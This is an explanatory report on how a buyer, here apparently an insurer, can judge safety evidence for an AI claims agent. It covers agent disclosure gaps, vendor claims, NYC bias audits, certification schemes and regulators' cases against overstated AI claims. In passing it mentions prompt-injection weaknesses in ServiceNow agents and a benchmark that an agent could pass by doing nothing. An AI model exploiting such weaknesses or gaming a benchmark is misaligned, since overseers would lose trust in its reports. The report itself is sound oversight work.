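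Two surveys published in November found gaps in how companies oversee their AI. Deccan Chronicle's *57% of Enterprises Deploy GenAI, but Just 15% Have Purpose-Built AI Testing* (2026) reports on a survey of 101 quality and technology leaders in the United States. In 37% of the companies that ran AI in production, no named person was responsible for its quality. That is only about 21 companies, and QualiZeal, which co-sponsored the survey, sells testing services. Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers. Over half said their AI could act on its own, and 87% saw a gap in approval and control.

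None of these surveys measured the quality of the companies' tests. They record what respondents said about their own companies, and the sponsor was often a business trying to sell them something.

### What agent developers publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) records what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public by the end of 2025. They were 12 chat applications, 5 agents that operate a web browser and 13 enterprise platforms, which companies use to automate business tasks. For each agent, the researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information, such as the risks the developer had evaluated, the results of its internal tests and any testing by outsiders.

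They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. The enterprise platforms, which are the most like the insurer's agent, had the most gaps:

| Type of agent | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|
| Enterprise platforms | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat applications | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and the researchers found no information on outside testing for 23. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that also build the underlying models. Makers of enterprise platforms mostly treated safety as data security and compliance with standards.

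In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer said that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the underlying model. Nearly all the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose makers had often published long safety reports. A buyer could easily mistake a report on Claude for one on any agent that uses Claude. Staufer and colleagues warn that buyers and regulators "may risk false assurance" in this way, since an agent's behavior also depends on its tools, memory and permissions.

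Some developers disclosed that a test had taken place but little else. HubSpot, which sells marketing and customer service software, named the firm that carried out a penetration test of its Breeze agents but didn't publish the methods or results. In a penetration test, security specialists try to break into a system. Buyers can't tell from HubSpot's disclosure which parts of the system the firm tested, what it found or whether HubSpot fixed any weaknesses.

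### Not published and not done

Staufer and colleagues used only public information, so the 25 developers with these gaps may have run safety tests without publishing them. The entries say "None found" where the researchers found no information, and "None" only where they could confirm that something didn't exist. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entries, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

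A company may have good reason to keep its results private, since a detailed list of weaknesses could help attackers. Some vendors share results only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Pan and colleagues also confirmed in their interviews that companies do a lot of testing that outsiders never see. But the teams they interviewed put quality before security, so many of those private results probably show more about how well the agent works than about how it fails.

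How much should missing results worry the insurer? Suppose half of all sellers have tested their agents carefully for safety, 30% of those sellers publish the results, and sellers who haven't tested have nothing to publish. Then the chance that a seller with no published results has done the tests is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5} \approx 41\%$$

The lack of published results lowers the insurer's estimate that the seller did the tests from 50% to only 41%. Suppose the insurer then offers to sign a confidentiality agreement and asks to see the results, and that 90% of sellers with unpublished results would agree. If this seller still produces nothing, the chance that it did the tests falls to about 7%. These percentages are invented, but in general a refusal to show results in private is much stronger evidence that the tests were not done than a failure to publish them.

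### Four vendors' statements

Buyers first see a vendor's own pages. The statements on four well-known enterprise vendors' pages are mostly careful, and none of the vendors says only that its product was "tested for safety". But a hurried reader could take each statement to mean more than the evidence beside it supports.

**Salesforce**, which sells a platform called Agentforce for building agents, gives the largest numbers. According to its announcement, *Trust in the Era of Agents*, the company reviewed more than 240 customer-facing AI capabilities before deployment in its 2026 fiscal year. The count is evidence of effort, but it doesn't show whether the reviews changed anything, because the announcement includes no test results and doesn't give the number of capabilities that reviewers changed, delayed or rejected. The announcement refers readers to a longer report with case studies of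 how reviews affected products.

In an earlier announcement, Salesforce wrote that testing models for qualities such as bias and privacy enables it "to ensure that its agents perform at the highest level". Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young criticize this inference from models to agents. But Salesforce also describes red teaming its AI products, both for deliberate attacks and for harm that users cause by accident.

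**ServiceNow**, whose software manages companies' internal requests and workflows, offers customers a tool for testing their agents. ServiceNow's *Agentic evaluation run results* explains that a language model reads the logs of an agent's work and scores it on measures such as task completeness and tool use. An AI-generated summary on the same page says this helps customers verify that agents "perform to expected standards before deployment", though the page warns that the summary may be inaccurate. Scores for task completeness and tool use could miss a serious failure, such as a leak of medical records by an agent that completed its task.

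ServiceNow is more candid about its protection against prompt injection, telling customers in *Now Assist Guardian* that the filter may miss some attempts. TechTarget reports that a security researcher found ServiceNow's agents vulnerable to such attacks when customers had configured them incorrectly, and that the company updated its setup instructions in response. The settings the insurer chooses would therefore be part of the system being tested.

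The AI Agent Index entry for ServiceNow's agents has "None found" under risks evaluated, internal safety results and outside testing. ServiceNow does offer a white paper on its method for testing language-model applications, so "None found" doesn't mean the company does no testing. But an insurer would still have to ask ServiceNow for the results of applying that method.

**Microsoft** sets the highest standard. When the company released a testing tool for its agent-building product, Gilboa (2026) asked in *Agent Evaluation in Microsoft Copilot Studio is now generally available* whether customers can trust an agent to behave "correctly, consistently, and safely — every time". Gilboa claims only that the tool helps answer this question, which is reasonable because even 3,000 passes in 3,000 tests are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.1%, by the rule of three. Microsoft has also published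 its data scientists' account of how they evaluate agents, which raises the question of how far anyone can trust the scores.

**Sierra** sells customer-service agents, some of which take payments. Sierra's *Simulations* argues that companies must test their own agents in simulated conversations before launch and after every change, which fits the evidence on how much a test result depends on the exact system tested. It also calls tau-bench, a benchmark Sierra developed, "the industry standard", but a benchmark can become a standard without being accurate. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could pass many of tau-bench's airline tasks by doing nothing, though Sierra may have fixed this fault since then.

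Sierra also quotes a customer whose technology team tried to trip up the agent and was pleased with how it responded, but the quotation doesn't include how many times the team tried or whether it ever succeeded. On the same page, Sierra mentions a payment-security certification and explains that the language model doesn't receive card details. This protects card numbers, but it isn't evidence that an agent would refuse an inflated invoice.

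All four vendors may show customers much more detailed test results than they publish on their websites. ServiceNow and Microsoft, among others, also offer tools for customers to test their own agents, which are useful because a vendor can't anticipate every customer's policies and data. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on a vendor's platform as the joint product of the vendor and the customer, neither of whom can see everything the other has contributed. If the insurer builds its claims agent this way, it will have to do much of the safety testing itself, however good the vendor's reputation is.

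### From fairness toolkits to agents

The best evidence that people misread test results comes from older tools. Researchers watched practitioners struggle with fairness scores and SHAP charts. Buyers may misread agent safety reports in the same way, but the strength of this analogy depends on whether the same causes of misreading are present with agents.

Time pressure was one reason practitioners in the think-aloud study of fairness toolkits copied example code. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues studied reviewed test results because reading the code would have taken too long. A claims manager who has to choose between three sellers by Friday will probably read only the summary from each.

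People also seem to trust popular tools on questions the tools don't answer. One of Kaur and colleagues' participants trusted an explanation tool because it was publicly available. Developers who treat a passing test suite as proof make a similar inference, as does a buyer reassured by the words "industry standard". People have good reason to trust both kinds of tool to do their calculations, but those calculations don't answer the question people are relying on them for.

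Specialists also pass results on to other people, and the caveats tend to get lost. Toolkit users wanted scorecards for customers and investors, and the product teams that van der Maden and colleagues interviewed chose metrics that their coworkers would accept. Agent vendors write for buyers who may never have run a test. If anything, results for agents pass through more organizations, because they may go from the model's developer to the seller, then to the insurer and finally to its customers.

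But few people understand the units on a SHAP chart, while almost anyone can understand "no unauthorized payment in 300 simulated claims". Readers may still assume that this result applies to far more situations than the testers tried. The toolkit studies are therefore weak evidence about how many readers would misinterpret such a result, or how, but better evidence that feeling confident doesn't protect readers from mistakes.

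Agents also make some failures easier to see. A biased fraud model can treat one group worse for years without any single decision looking wrong, while an agent's payment to the wrong person is an obvious error once somebody finds it. A buyer who overestimated what a test shows may therefore soon discover the mistake, but only if the failures come to light, which in insurance can take months.

Many participants in the toolkit studies were new to the tools, so the findings may apply less to the largest AI companies, which employ specialists to design safety tests and publish long reports on them. They are more relevant to small sellers, since most of the teams that van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had no dedicated infrastructure for evaluation. Most buyers aren't specialists either, and even specialists make mistakes, as Anthropic's revised explanation of its cybersecurity incidents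 shows.

The samples are the weakest part of the argument. The main observational studies were small, several date from 2023 or earlier, and most of the wider research that Deng and colleagues reviewed relies on practitioners' own accounts of their work. Practitioners may have learned from the criticism since then. But the 2026 surveys, whose respondents work with agents, suggest that confidence is still higher than the controls justify.

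The analogy gives an insurer enough reason to assume that its staff could read too much into the seller's six items, and to check whether they do, but it is too weak to support a general claim such as "most buyers misread agent safety reports".

### Watching buyers read

Researchers would need to watch buyers at work to support a statement like that. Kaur and colleagues observed data scientists, and Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers. The group most like the insurer's staff was the 35 HR employees who read a fairness dashboard in Verheyden and colleagues' study. None of these studies observed a buyer reading an agent's safety report before deciding what the agent may do.

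Such a study wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could give claims managers a file like the seller's, with planted faults such as a red-team report on an older version of the agent. Half the managers would get the usual summary, and the other half would get the same results with the scope written beside each one. Each manager would then set a payment limit and estimate how many unauthorized payments the agent might make in 200,000 claims. Based on the 300 simulated claims, a good answer would be a range from zero to about 2,000, and a manager who confidently answered "none" would have misread the result.

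If 70% of managers misread the plain summary and 40% misread the fuller version, a study would need about 42 people in each group, or about 84 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By comparison, Verheyden and colleagues studied 70 HR employees and job seekers. Interviews afterwards could show why managers misread the summaries.

Before the insurer signs the contract, it could have two employees separately read the seller's file and write down what the agent has shown it can do, under what conditions, and how often it might still fail. If one writes "it won't overpay" and the other writes "it didn't pay more than $500 in 300 simulated claims", the insurer should resolve the difference before it sets the payment limit.

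## Certificates and outside audits: telling a real check from assurance theater

The last item in the seller's file is a one-page certificate signed by an outsider. It doesn't show whether the outsider tried to get the agent to make a bad payment or only read the seller's documents about preventing bad payments. A claims manager may still trust it more than anything the seller wrote because of the outsider's signature.

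### Auditing the work or the paperwork

Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1999) traces the rise of auditing to political demands for accountability and control. An auditor can't watch everything a hospital or company does, so auditors often examine the organization's own system of control, such as its procedures, records and sign-offs. Organizations respond by arranging their work so that it leaves the right records. Power argued that people expect more from audits than audits can deliver, that it is unclear how audits produce assurance, and that they often have harmful side effects on the organizations audited.

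Suppose the seller of the insurer's agent requires a manager to review the agent's test results every month. An auditor finds twelve signed reviews for the year and reports that the requirement is being met. If the tests checked only for payments above $500, the auditor's report would still be accurate, even though the tests could never have caught a $300 payment for damage the policy excludes.

Checking records can be worthwhile, since a company that never reviews its test results is probably worse than one that does. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2021) argued that audit trails tend to perpetuate themselves because people get used to producing accounts that others can audit, but also concluded that auditing isn't inherently harmful and may add value.

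Critics of AI audits call the bad ones "audit washing" or "assurance theater". Audit washing, named by analogy with greenwashing, is the use of an audit to make a company look more responsible than it is. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, use the term for false assurance from companies' internal audits. "Assurance theater" extends the older phrase "security theater", which critics have also applied to red teaming. Unlike "washing", which suggests that somebody wants a flattering result, theater can happen even if everyone involved is sincere.

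Buyers can rarely prove what a seller intended, so it is more useful to ask about the check itself:

- Could the check have failed?
- Who chose what to examine?
- Who paid for it?
- Who saw the full result?
- Did anything change because of it?

The possibility of failure matters most, because a check that everyone passes carries no information. Suppose half of all sellers have safe agents, 90% of those sellers can get a certain certificate, and 80% of the other sellers can get it too. The chance that a certified seller's agent is safe is

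$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 53\%$$

The certificate raises the insurer's estimate that the agent is safe from 50% to only 53%. If only 20% of sellers with unsafe agents could get it, the estimate would rise to 82%. An easy certificate is more informative when it is missing. With the easy certificate in this example, a seller who couldn't get one would have only a 33% chance of having a safe agent.

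### What New York's bias audits compute

The best evidence on these questions comes from hiring software. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. These employers must have an independent auditor conduct a "bias audit" every year, and they must publish a summary of the results. They must also tell candidates that they use such a tool.

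The auditor must calculate the selection-rate ratio from the fairness report, which the law calls an impact ratio. The auditor calculates one for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, relative to the group with the highest selection rate. The law doesn't require any calculation for age or disability.

Many tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. The result can differ greatly from the rates at which employers select people from each group. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and 250 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00, which indicates no disparity. If the employer interviews only the 100 top scorers, and 90 of them are men, women get interviews at a ninth of the men's rate, and an auditor who followed the rules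 exactly could miss it.

Missing data can also change the result. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 of these audits, published in 44 reports up to November 2024. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the lowest and highest rates that a group could have if all the unknown applicants belonged to it:

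$$\frac{s}{n+x} \le \text{selection rate} \le \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Here $n$ is the number of applicants known to be in the group, $s$ is the number of those the tool selected, and $x$ is the number of applicants whose group is unknown. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, for a ratio of 0.90, and another 250 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 250 were women and the tool rejected them all, it selected 36% of women, and the ratio is 0.72.

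By this method, 70% of the published ratios could fall below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on an extreme assumption. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

### An audit without a pass mark

An employer can't fail a Local Law 144 audit in the ordinary sense. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a Q&A from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says employers don't have to take any particular action because of an audit's results. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.30 can publish the number and still comply with Local Law 144, although other laws prohibit discrimination.

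Some auditors added their own verdicts. Gerchick and colleagues found one that rated tools as having "passed" various standards, even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

Other audits could hardly have found bias even if it existed. An auditor who decides that an employer has too little real data may use "test data", for which the city sets no requirements. About 16% of the reports used test data. In some audits, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores will be about equal for men and women however biased the tool is, so such an audit can't show whether the tool is biased. Another vendor's test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

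These were a minority, since 75% of the reports used data from real applicants. The results weren't all favorable either, as 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.80. Unlike a test on random scores, the calculation could produce an unfavorable result when auditors had real data.

### Who chooses the data and the auditor

The rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. An employer may also limit the data to certain periods or regions, as long as the published summary explains the data's source.

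*Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts about how New York City's bias audits of hiring algorithms worked in practice. One auditor said that a dishonest firm "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". This auditor and others said they would never do so, but readers of a finished audit would have trouble telling whether someone had. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half of Americans are. The city's rules prohibit audits based on guesses like this.

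Getting data was often the hardest part. The law applies to employers, but vendors usually build the tools and hold the information about them. Auditors described confidentiality agreements that kept data from them, and one had to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor". The insurer is in a similar position. It will be responsible for what the agent does to its customers, but it may have to persuade the seller to let anyone examine the agent.

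An audit may also include very little of an employer's own data, because employers that use the same tool can pool their records, even if they hire for different jobs. Gerchick and colleagues found what appeared to be the same results in reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington for tools from the vendor HireVue. Pooling is legal, and it gives small employers enough data for a meaningful calculation. But two employers can set different cutoffs on the same tool, so a good ratio for the pool doesn't show that either one treats applicants equally.

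The city's definition of independence excludes anyone who works for the employer or vendor, helped to develop the tool or has a financial interest in either company. An employer can still choose and pay its auditor, and the city has no list of approved auditors. Groves and colleagues learned that some early audits came from another department of the same company, which the city's definition seems to rule out.

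The auditors disagreed about how closely to work with clients. Some offered advice on fixing the problems they found, and one argued that working closely with clients improved their data and therefore the audit. Others thought an auditor should only assess. Two who held this view refused to call themselves auditors because they sold advice, which they found more lucrative. An auditor who helps fix a tool may do more good than one who only assesses it, but will have to evaluate the results of their own advice at the next audit.

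### Who saw the results

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the required audit reports and notices in the fall of 2023, as if they were applying for jobs. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer's website and job listings. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice about their use of a tool.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Two employers could use identical software, and only the one that gave the scores more weight than any other factor would need an audit. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because outsiders who find no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one. Of the 26 employers who replied to the researchers,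 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

Most employers in the sample hire Cornell University graduates, and the law had been in force for only a few months. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers sent by email. But Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

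Several audit firms said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. Wright and colleagues also identified an employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.80 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool. An employer could rationally hide a bad audit, because the maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while publishing a low ratio could help someone win a much larger discrimination case.

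The published numbers are weaker evidence of hiding than they first appear. Of 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues examined, only nine were below 0.80, although auditors had said in interviews that many tools, perhaps most, fall below the threshold. But a tool falls below it if any of its ratios does, and the reports had about 30 ratios each. If each ratio had a nine in 386 chance of being low, independently of the others, the share of reports with at least one low ratio would be

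$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{9}{386}\right)^{30} \approx 51\%$$

This is close to the 53% of audits that Gerchick and colleagues later found. The match may be partly luck, because low ratios probably cluster in certain tools, but many tools could have a low ratio even if only a small share of all ratios are low. The auditors' accounts of clients who paid for audits and didn't publish them are better evidence.

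Audits in other fields can be even harder to see. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that organizations don't always have to disclose audit reports, which makes it harder for the public and other auditors to learn what a good audit looks like. The insurer has an advantage over a job applicant because it can refuse to sign the contract until it has read the full report behind the certificate.

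### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025 an audit by the New York State Comptroller concluded that the city's enforcement of the law had been ineffective over its first two years.

The city relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling the city's 311 hotline. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls never reached the right agency. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. An auditor who had only read the city's complaint procedures could easily have missed these failures.

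City officials reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about the auditors' independence and the quality of their data. Nobody had fully investigated these, so some may not be actual violations. But the city's reviewers hadn't followed their own formal procedure or asked the city's technology office for help, although both were available.

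The city agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints and closer reviews of published audits. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations. The city said it had limited resources and no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence isn't a very persuasive reason, because the city's hotline sent most of the test complaints elsewhere.

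Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a firm that conducts these audits, so they benefit if employers expect stricter enforcement. Cunningham and Witt, lawyers who advise employers, also warned in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (August 2026) that enforcement could tighten quickly if the city acts on the recommendations. They were writing eight months after the Comptroller's audit and still described tighter enforcement as a possibility.

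### Why paperwork is easier to audit

Auditors may examine documents because documents are what they have the tools and access to examine. Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems or build tools for auditors, and cataloged 390 tools. More than 180 of the tools help auditors set or manage standards, mostly through statements of principle, checklists and documentation templates. Only 8% of these standards tools include any code or data. More than 110 tools help measure a system's performance, and only two help auditors explain their results to other people.

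The catalog covers what was publicly available by September 2023, mostly in English. Counting tools doesn't show how useful they are or how often anyone uses them, and one good tool for reporting results might be more useful than 75 statements of principle. But the interviews suggested that auditors lacked help with much of the work. They had trouble finding out where companies used AI, getting trustworthy data and applying consistent standards. In an earlier survey of 152 audit practitioners, which Ojewale and colleagues cite, only 7% used a standard framework for the whole audit. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023) argues that without common standards, nobody can easily verify a claim that an AI product "has been audited".

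Companies also decide which outsiders get access. One auditor from a civil society group complained that companies usually admit people who are "willing to say nice things" about their technology. Others said that platforms ask researchers to disclose a study's purpose before giving them data, which lets the platforms prepare for the study.

Some journalists preferred to investigate without inside access. One said that "inside access can actually be a trap", because an insider sees only what the company chooses to show, and analyzed a system's outputs instead. An insurer could test a claims agent the same way, by hiring someone to submit invented claims, with inflated invoices and photos of the wrong kitchen, through the ordinary customer website of a test copy of the agent. The seller wouldn't know which claims were coming.

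### What three certificates would show

The seller's certificate could be one of several kinds, and they examine very different things.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", which means the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organization uses to manage its AI. Separate certification bodies assess whether companies meet these requirements.

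SOC 2 is an accountant's report, although sellers often call it a certificate. It uses criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the company may add any of availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report assesses whether the company's controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year.

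AIUC-1 is a newer standard specifically for AI agents, from a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. It covers areas such as security, safety and reliability, and combines a review of a company's controls with outside testing of its agent.

| Certificate or report | What the assessor mainly examines | What the insurer could learn | What it might still not know |
|---|---|---|---|
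| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the seller manages AI | Someone is responsible for the agent's risks and reviews them | How often the agent pays a bad claim |
| SOC 2, Type 2 | Whether chosen controls worked over a period | Former employees lost access to claimants' files | Whether a claimant can talk the agent into a payment |
| AIUC-1 | Controls on the agent, and its behavior in tests | How the agent responded to certain attacks | Whether the tests included inflated repair invoices |

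ISO/IEC 42001 fits Power's description of auditing a system of control most closely. A seller could deserve this certificate even if its agent mishandles 5% of claims, as long as the seller had properly identified the risk, assigned it to someone and followed its own process for dealing with it. The certificate is still useful information about the seller, because a company without such a process may not notice when an update makes its agent worse.

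A SOC 2 report can come closer to the insurer's concerns if the seller included processing integrity, which covers whether the system's processing is complete, accurate and authorized. The accountant might then test whether the payment system blocks a payment above $500. The report also lists the tests and any exceptions, which are cases where a control didn't work. Sellers usually share the report under a confidentiality agreement, so the insurer should read the exceptions instead of accepting a logo on a website.

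AIUC-1 is the most relevant of the three because it involves testing the agent. The company behind it also arranges insurance for agents. If it has to pay when a certified agent fails, it has more reason to reject bad agents than if it only collected a fixed fee from the seller. But it also needs customers, and the insurer would still have to check the details of the tests, as with the red-team report.

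All three leave the seller some choice about scope. A company could certify the department that builds its chatbot, then put the certificate on a page advertising its claims agent. Before relying on the certificate, the insurer should check that it covers the right company, product and period, and ask whether any applicant has ever been refused one.

### The case for imperfect audits

A flawed audit that people can read is easier to correct than a hiring tool that nobody has examined. Critics of Local Law 144's audits learned almost everything they know about them from the published audits. Before the law, an employer could use a biased hiring tool without anyone outside the company seeing its selection rates. Because of the law, researchers could collect 116 sets of results and discover that some were based on random numbers.

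Employers' reluctance to publish also suggests that the audits could have consequences, since a company has no reason to hide a harmless one. Once an audit records a low ratio, the employer's lawyers know about it, and it may become evidence in court. One auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues thought the reports could support lawsuits or regulatory action, though another pointed out how hard it would be for a rejected applicant to prove discrimination.

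The law also gave people practice. Auditors described clients who first denied that their tools could be biased, then despaired, and finally accepted the results. Some clients had thought they couldn't be biased because they didn't collect data on sex or ethnicity. Auditors said the process led some companies to document their AI systems and make wider changes. One compared the law to the first pancake, which always turns out badly but has to be made before the better ones. These accounts come from people who sell audits, but some of them were also frank about the law's failings. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), whose company built software for these audits, described the problems they ran into so that other cities and states could write better laws.

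Audits in other fields have improved. After a series of accounting scandals, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, which bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. The act also created a board to oversee auditors. Groves and colleagues suggest a similar body for algorithm audits.

Pollution audits offer more direct evidence. Wright and colleagues cite research that found auditors reporting false data, including a 2013 study by Duflo and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In an experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These changes made the auditors more truthful and led the factories to cut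 their pollution. AI audits could adopt all three changes.

Singapore has tried a less formal approach. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and Singapore's media regulator ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organizations that used generative AI with 16 testing firms. The firms tested real applications in the settings where they were used. Participants learned, among other things, that teams have to work out which risks matter for the particular use, that suitable test data is rarely available at the start, that testers may need to examine steps inside an application as well as its final output, and that AI models used to judge results need careful handling. An insurer would learn more from this kind of test than from a standard checklist. But the participants volunteered, and the pilot was designed to develop testing methods. It doesn't show that outside testing prevents harm,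 or how testers would behave if a bad result could lose their client a sale.

New York's audits hadn't improved much after two years, which is the strongest evidence against waiting for audits to improve. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports for 2023 but 2024 successors for only 13 of them, although the law requires an audit every year. Connecticut based parts of its new law on New York's, but Cunningham and Witt explain that when it takes effect in October 2027, it will require employers to give notice of their tools, not to audit them. Courts there may still consider an employer's bias testing when they decide discrimination claims, so companies will have some reason to do it well. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) had already concluded that audits were unlikely to make companies accountable without attention to the institutions around them.

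An imperfect audit can also do harm if it replaces a better check. If the insurer skips the 300 test claims it would otherwise have run because the seller has a certificate, it may end up knowing less than it would have without the certificate. Imperfect audits are most useful when the buyer also does its own testing and can read the full audit results.

### Outside auditors for the largest AI developers

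Governments are now extending outside audits to the companies that build the most capable models. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026. According to Reuters, which reported the deadline on December 3, minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before those standards exist.

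Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028. Judging by New York's experience, the details to watch are who may act as an auditor, how much of each report the public can read, and what happens when a report finds problems.

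Neither arrangement would cover the seller of the claims agent unless that seller were also one of these developers. Auditing the company that developed the agent's model would not replace testing the agent itself.

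## Writing and checking a claim that the evidence supports

The claim "independently tested for safety" could mislead the insurer even if everything in the seller's file is accurate. US regulators have acted against AI companies that, in the regulators' view, claimed more than their evidence supported. None of the cases below involves an agent, but they show which parts of a claim tend to need evidence.

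### Claims that regulators challenged

From late 2018 to early 2024, IntelliVision advertised its facial recognition software on its website with claims such as "zero gender or racial bias". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against deceptive advertising, compared these claims with the company's evidence in the complaint *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*. The FTC did the same for Workado, which sells a detector of AI-written text, in *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025). The Texas Attorney General investigated Pieces Technologies, whose software summarizes patients' conditions for hospital staff.

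| Company | Claim | What the regulator concluded |
|---|---|---|
| IntelliVision | One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | Outside the top 100 on one error measure in federal tests |
| IntelliVision | Trained on millions of faces | Trained on about 100,000 people's faces, plus altered copies |
| IntelliVision | Zero gender or racial bias | Error rates differed by sex and region of birth |
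| Workado | 98% accurate | About 53% accurate on AI-generated text that wasn't academic |
| Pieces | Fewer than 1 "severe hallucination" per 100,000 | Rate "likely inaccurate" |

All three companies settled, so no court decided whether the regulators were right. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its error rate accurately. CyberScoop reported that Workado didn't formally acknowledge wrongdoing either.

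IntelliVision did submit its software to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tested it in 2019, 2022 and 2023 and published the results online. The company could truthfully have advertised the software as "independently tested", and most buyers would have assumed that it did well. An insurer who reads the same words about a claims agent should ask what the tester found.

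The FTC alleged that the model behind Workado's detector was trained to classify only academic writing, while customers were submitting marketing text. A customer who believed the 98% claim and checked 1,000 AI-written advertisements would expect the detector to miss 20 of them. At 53%, it would miss 470. A claims agent's 97% pass rate could mislead in the same way if the test prompts came from general chat and the agent mostly reads repair invoices.

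Pieces' rate was hard to interpret without knowing what counted as severe, and whether the 100,000 were summaries, sentences or something else. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* explains that the settlement requires the company's advertising to disclose how it defines such metrics. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that Pieces may instead have an outside auditor substantiate them. Supporting a very low error rate takes a lot of checking. If the unit is a summary, the rule of three implies that someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe error, which would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each. Pieces had enough summaries to do this, having generated more than 5.4 million according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate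 generative AI advertising*.

The two-page *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) is probably the most useful document for anyone writing a safety claim. Ferguson, an FTC commissioner, supported the charge that IntelliVision had misrepresented its software as unbiased, but he didn't want the FTC to define bias. People disagree about whether unequal error rates always amount to bias, and he thought the question was open. But IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, so the company had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation a customer might give the word.

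"Safe" has at least as many reasonable interpretations as "unbiased". By the same reasoning, a seller who writes "tested for safety" could need evidence about overpayments, leaked medical records and wrongly rejected claims, while one who writes "made no payment above $500 in 300 simulated claims" needs evidence for much less. Ferguson wrote as a single commissioner, though his opinion relies on FTC policies from 1984.

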